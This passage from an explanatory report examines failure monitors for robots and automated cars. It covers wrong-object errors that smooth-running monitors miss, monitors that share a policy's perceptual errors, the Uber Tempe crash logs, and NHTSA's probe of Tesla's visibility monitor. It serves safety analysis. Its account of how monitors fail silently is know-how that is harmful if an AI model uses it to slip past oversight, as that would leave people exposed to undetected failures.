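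The conclusion also depends on what counts as perception. Siyao and colleagues list stopping too far away as a separate kind of error, in which the agent misjudges its distance from the target. Misjudged distance could also count as a perceptual error, as it would if an object detector placed a chair a metre too close. Perception would then account for 39 per cent of the failures to reach the target instead of 9 per cent. Some of the body errors may have occurred simply because the agents had no sense of touch. When a leg pressed against a low table outside the camera's view, nothing in the agent's input showed the contact directly.

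### The wrong object, picked up smoothly

Suppose a robot told to fetch the vinegar takes the bottle of bleach beside it and carries the bleach to the salad without hesitating. Its movements are as smooth as in a successful run, nothing falls, and the robot is on schedule. A monitor can detect the failure only by comparing the bottle with the instruction.

Progress Probes would probably miss this mistake because it responds only to delay, and the activations of a policy that has mistaken the bleach for vinegar may indicate normal progress. FAIL-Detect would have little to flag if bleach bottles also appeared in its successful runs. SAFE and Hide-and-Seek could learn to recognise the mistake from failed runs, but only if those runs included similar mistakes and the policy's activations differed when it held the wrong bottle.

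A more basic limitation is that ReAP does not receive the instruction. Its detector receives images, and its predictor receives images and the proposed movements. If the robot reaches for the bleach in the same way in two runs, once because its owner asked for it and once by mistake, ReAP computes the same score both times. It can still detect a wrong object in a scene where the robot always has the same task, because the correct object never changes.

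The main results for Hide-and-Seek, Progress Probes and ReAP combine all kinds of failure, so they don't show how many wrong-object errors the monitors caught. Park and colleagues show one run in which OpenVLA grasped the wrong object, but it then dropped the object and stalled, so an alarm in that run could have been a response to the drop or the stall. The tasks Bhardwaj and colleagues used on the real arm, such as stacking blocks and moving an open bag without spilling its contents, mostly test handling.

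*FRAMES* tested wrong objects separately, and the monitor caught all ten cases in which the robot lifted the blue box. The researchers withheld the objects' names and positions in that task, so the monitor had to recognise the box from the images. Ten cases is a small sample, however, and a monitor that catches only 74 per cent of such errors on average would still catch all ten in about one test out of twenty. Red and blue boxes are also easier to tell apart than two bottles with similar labels.

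### When the monitor makes the same mistake

A person steered the robot in all the *FRAMES* trials. In those with the blue box, the person chose the wrong box on purpose, so no policy had misread the scene. The trials show that the monitor can recognise a wrong object when the scene is clear. They do not test the harder case, in which something in the scene, such as glare, has misled a policy and may mislead the monitor too.

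*HumanCLAW* provides some evidence about this case. Before the figure carries out certain skills, a verifier checks the current view with a short question, such as whether the body has arrived at the target. In 100 episodes with the model Gemma-4-31B, the agent reached the target in 27 per cent of episodes with the verifier and 2 per cent without it. The verifier uses the same view as the agent but not the agent's long written history, which may wrongly record that the agent was close to the target. A second check of the same image can therefore correct mistakes that come from the history.

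The verifier corrects fewer mistakes that come from the image itself. In the main experiment, which included the verifier, agents still stopped too far from the target in about 1,100 episodes. The verifier should have checked at each stop whether the agent had arrived, so it evidently missed these errors. Some were small, because the limit of 20 centimetres is strict. With a limit of 1 metre, Gemini-3.1 would have reached the target in 52.5 per cent of episodes instead of 42.4.

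To test directly whether a monitor shares a policy's perceptual errors, researchers could compare how often it catches the policy's own mistakes and how often it catches staged ones. Zhou and colleagues' scene, in which the robot picked up soup instead of salad dressing, would suit this test. Researchers could collect 50 such runs, then have a person steer the robot to the soup 50 times in scenes where the policy had chosen correctly. If the monitor caught 48 of the steered runs but only 30 of the policy's own, the scenes that mislead the policy would probably mislead the monitor too. Repeating the test with a camera on the other side of the table, and then with a different vision-language model, would show which change removes more of the shared errors.

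## Evidence from vehicles in service

Most evidence about perceptual errors on public roads comes from crashes, which researchers can't repeat under controlled conditions as they can laboratory errors. But these errors had real consequences, and for one crash, investigators published what the software recorded in the last seconds before impact.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the software. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The radar first detected the woman when the car was about 107 metres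 away, travelling at 71 kilometres per hour. The software tracked her from then until the crash but never labelled her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stays in place | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays in place | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane beside the car's | None |
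| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays in place | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane beside the car's | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays in place, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency but holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |

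The changing labels mattered because the software used them to predict where an object would go. It usually predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, and that an object labelled "other" would stay in place. Normally it also used the object's earlier positions. But whenever the label changed, it did not use those positions and treated the woman as a new object. Until 1.5 seconds before the impact, it never predicted that she would enter the car's path.

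A correct label might not have solved the problem immediately, because the software gave pedestrians an expected destination only if they were near a crosswalk. It could predict from their movement that they would cross elsewhere, but only while it continued to label them as pedestrians.

The log contained two usable signs of trouble. The label changed, which would have violated the class rule for recorded data, and the recorded positions moved across the road towards the car's lane whatever the label was. The software used neither as a warning and reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so the error was silent until the alert 0.2 seconds before the impact.

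An automatic response to the changing labels could have stopped the car before the impact. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, and allowed it to increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, the car needed about 41 metres to stop. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, it had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before the impact. The lidar label first changed 4.2 seconds before the impact, so a monitor that reacted at once would have had a lead time of about two seconds.

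Whether such a monitor would have been practical depends on how often labels changed when nothing was wrong. Uber could have measured this, because its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. If harmless changes were common, the car could have slowed slightly after a change instead of braking hard.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* says Uber then ran the recorded sensor data through a September 2018 version of the software. According to Uber, this version labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. This shows that the sensor data were good enough to avoid the crash, but not how much the retained positions contributed, because the new version included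 other changes. Uber also ran the test itself, on a crash it already knew about.

### Causes outside perception

The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had designed it to withhold braking for one second. Uber added this delay because it feared false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision within its limits. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

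The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact 1.2 seconds before the collision. With constant braking at 7 metres per second squared, it needed about 27 metres to stop. The police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 times the acceleration of gravity on that road, which gives a stopping distance of about 21 metres. Full braking at that moment might just have prevented the collision, with no margin for delay.

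Removing only the one-second delay would have helped much less. Because the braking could increase only slowly, the car would still have hit the woman at over 50 kilometres per hour, compared with 63 in the crash. If the braking had reached 7 metres per second squared immediately, the car would have hit her at about 28 kilometres per hour. Uber later removed the delay, allowed braking to increase four times as fast, and let the car brake hard even when this could only reduce the impact of a collision, not prevent it.

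The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency brake, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's set-up switched both off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies thought their radars might interfere because they used the same frequencies, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement and found that its system would have avoided the collision in 17 of them. In the other three, the impact speed would have been below 16 kilometres per hour.

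The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates the benefit. But when the testing organisation Thatcham Research repeated the scene on a closed course with a dummy and a standard Volvo, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. A simpler reference system was therefore already on board but could not act. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its own radars, agreed on braking priorities with Volvo, and left Volvo's system on.

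The operator was watching a video on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the software. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

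### How early must a supervisor be warned?

About 19 minutes before the crash, on the same drive, the software alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. With the same delay, an alert at the first change in the lidar label would have put her in control 1.2 seconds before the impact, and she would have had to brake fully at once. This is a single measurement, but it shows why an alert early enough for automatic braking can be too late for a human supervisor.

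On a motorway, a supervisor needs more distance. At 30 metres per second, a driver who takes three seconds to respond travels 90 metres before braking and another 60 metres while braking at 7.5 metres per second squared. If fog hides everything more than 100 metres away, an alert that depends on detecting a stopped vehicle comes too late, so the monitor has to warn about the fog before any vehicle comes into view.

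### Tesla's visibility monitor

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it and be ready to take over. In mid-2021, Tesla began to replace cameras and radar with cameras alone. It also introduced a monitor called the degradation detection system, which is meant to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver. An alert from this monitor can be correct even if the road is empty and perception has made no error.

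The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened a preliminary investigation (PE24031) in October 2024 after four reported crashes. The closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), counts nine crashes, one fatal and one causing an injury. In the crashes it had reviewed, the agency found that the system had failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, had given no alert until immediately before the crash, or both.

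Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, though the summary does not give the number. The monitor either failed to detect the poor visibility or did not warn the driver in time. According to NHTSA, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead, or never detected it, in "each of these crashes". This phrase most naturally refers to the further crashes. It would not fit the fatal crash among the original nine, in which the car hit a pedestrian, as Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* notes.

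In the further crashes, perception missed a vehicle, and the monitor that should have warned the driver that perception might miss something gave no alert or reacted too late. If the same glare or dust misled both, this was a common-cause failure, but the summary does not establish that because it does not explain why the monitor failed.

Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. It might not have prevented those three, because a driver who gets an earlier alert must still react. An analysis of crashes also cannot show how many new false alarms the update causes, because those occur on ordinary drives.

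On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles. The opening summary describes concerns about the updated monitor as well as the original. NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. It also planned to analyse six more recent incidents that might be related. Both summaries say the data "raise concerns", which is weaker than finding a safety defect.

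### What the agency asked Tesla

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The requests show which facts the agency considers relevant, but not what the answers will be.

NHTSA asks Tesla for the counts of true and false positives and negatives for two versions of the monitor, which Tesla calls Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. The agency could use these counts to calculate each version's detection and false-alarm rates on Tesla's test data. It also asks for the alarm thresholds and the reasons for any changes to them.

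NHTSA asks how many examples of fog, glare and dust the training and test data contained, because an overall detection rate can hide poor results in rare conditions. It also asks for ten randomly selected training examples of each condition that triggers the monitor.

Other requests concern lead time. Tesla must state how long the monitor takes to recognise poor visibility after the condition first comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver. For each crash, the agency also asks for the time between the last visibility alert and the impact, and whether each alert was visual, visual and audible, or not shown to the driver.

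According to the letter, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. The letter asks for Tesla's reasons and any studies of how the change affected safety. A driver who is looking at a phone could miss a silent yellow message, but drivers may start to ignore a red alert with a chime if it sounds too often. To decide which effect is larger, engineers would have to measure how often and how quickly drivers respond to each version.

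NHTSA also asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether these changes caused the system to miss more real hazards. Uber faced the same trade-off when it introduced the one-second delay.

Another NHTSA investigation concerned unnecessary braking. *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds*, on the website CarComplaints, reports that drivers had complained of their cars suddenly slowing by 16 to 32 kilometres per hour at highway speeds with no vehicle in front. Reported incidents fell from 45 in 2024 to 19 in 2025 and three in early 2026. NHTSA closed the case, citing Tesla's updates, the decline in incidents and the low hazard. Fewer complaints about braking don't show whether the cars now miss more obstacles.

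The request that attracted the most attention is for messages, test records and technical reports related to "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla had submitted during the preliminary investigation. NHTSA considers the document relevant to changes in the monitor and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The title suggests that someone at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but the document is weak evidence until its contents are public, because it could report a test, argue for a design or describe an older version.

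### Tesla's defence

Tesla's first argument is that the driver is responsible for supervising the car. Tesla states in a footnote on its website that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the vehicle autonomous. If drivers always watched the road, a missed alert would often do no harm, because they would notice the glare or fog themselves.

NHTSA questions whether Tesla's other public statements support this. Its letter quotes a post by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, claiming that FSD "can operate in all conditions". Musk was replying to a post that said FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. The agency asks Tesla whether the claim matches FSD's abilities and whether it could mislead drivers. The agency also notes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions were beyond what FSD could handle.

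The second argument is that better processing has solved the glare problem. In an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla announced "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminates the degradation that glare causes. The name suggests that the software uses the sensor's raw measurements instead of a processed picture. That could recover detail lost in processing, but not detail from pixels that had already reached their maximum value, or light that fog or dust had kept from reaching the camera. NHTSA has asked for test results, a technical description and a list of the cars that have the feature.

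Musk argued that radar made perception worse. Jalopnik quotes him as writing that vision had become so good that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio, the strength of useful information compared with interference. This is plausible in some situations, such as when radar registers an overhead sign as an obstacle and the camera correctly shows a clear road. Combining the two can then cause unnecessary braking. But that is a reason to combine them carefully, and Musk's argument is weakest in fog or glare, where the camera is less reliable than usual.

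The complaints about phantom braking do not clearly support Musk either. They increased when Tesla switched to cameras alone, although removing radar, a source of false alarms, should have reduced them. But they also increased after Tesla announced a recall over the problem in 2021. Publicity may have prompted more drivers to report incidents, so the rise does not prove that removing radar made the cars worse.

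### Where the case stands

Tesla originally had until 12 August 2026 to answer. Electrek (2026) reports that an incomplete response could cost it up to $27,874 per day, capped at about $139 million. On 6 August, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight answers, including those on "Radar Saves Us", photon counting, the individual crashes and unnecessary braking. The answers on the monitor's true and false positives and on the yellow alert remained due in August.

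An engineering analysis is the last stage before NHTSA closes a case or pushes for a recall. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described the investigation as still under way after a crash on 13 October 2026. In that crash, a Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active. If his account is correct, the crash also raises the question of whether the car detected that he was asleep.

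### Recalls of driverless taxis

A driverless taxi has no supervisor in the driver's seat to warn, so its software has to respond to an alarm by itself. In 2026, Zoox issued a recall over heavy smoke, which can obscure a camera's view much as dust does. Waymo issued one over flooded roads. There, the software detected the water and the car slowed down, but then drove on. A monitor for missed hazards would not have prevented this, because the software had already detected the water.

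The division between perception and decision is less clear if the software detected the water but misjudged its depth, which engineers could call a perceptual error. If the software estimated the depth correctly and still planned to drive through, the fault would lie in the planning rules.

The same distinction applies to Waymo's recalls over closed freeway lanes. A car can enter a closed lane because its software misses the cones, or because it detects the cones but fails to conclude that the lane is closed. Both faults lead to the same movement, so engineers need the software's record of detected objects to tell them apart, as they did in Tempe.

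### Errors that leave no record

Crashes reveal only a small part of what happens on the road. If glare hides a cyclist from the cameras but the cyclist turns off in time, or the driver notices the cyclist and brakes, there may be no report. NHTSA did not learn of any of the nine Tesla crashes through a complaint filed with its defects office. It learned of two from Tesla and seven from the media or from the crash reports that manufacturers must file.

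For the same reason, investigators can't calculate the monitor's detection rate from the nine crashes alone. Suppose drivers encounter dangerous glare 1,000 times, the monitor warns them in time 991 times, and the other nine encounters end in crashes. The detection rate is 99.1 per cent, but investigators who study only the crashes find that the monitor failed nine times out of nine. They would find the same if there had been only 100 encounters and 91 timely warnings, a detection rate of 91 per cent.

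A crash rate also requires a measure of exposure, such as the distance driven with FSD in poor visibility. NHTSA has asked for Tesla's monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024. Those figures would show how far people drive with FSD, but not how much of that driving is in fog or into a low sun.

Using the mileage of Tesla's whole fleet to calculate FSD's crash rate in glare would make the rate look far too low. In one of the posts that NHTSA quotes, Tesla claims that its global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, or roughly 200 million miles a day.

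Tesla's own records may also be incomplete. The company told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying and analysing all FSD crashes uniformly. The agency believes this may have led to under-reporting during parts of the period. A search for crashes labelled "glare" will miss any that nobody labelled, so the count of nine is a minimum.

Reports can also arrive late. Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 on 27 June 2024, seven months later. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's reporting because the company had filed numerous reports several months or more after the crashes (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). Late reports delay investigations, and any crash count made before they arrive will be too low.

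Outside researchers know even less, because companies can keep parts of their reports confidential. Tesla redacts the crash description, the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area, according to TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes*. The article describes two crashes from October 2025 in which Teslas stopped on freeways and other vehicles hit them. Electrek matched both to redacted reports showing that a driver-assistance system had been active.

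A car may have stopped on a freeway because of a ghost obstacle, which would be a perceptual error, or because the system stopped it after the driver fell asleep or became ill. The unredacted parts of the reports fit both explanations, and they do not show whether the system was FSD or Tesla's simpler Autopilot. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) reported three more deaths for which the records leave the same question open. To show a perceptual error, investigators would need to compare the camera images with the objects the software detected. The NTSB could do this in Tempe because Uber gave it the sensor data.
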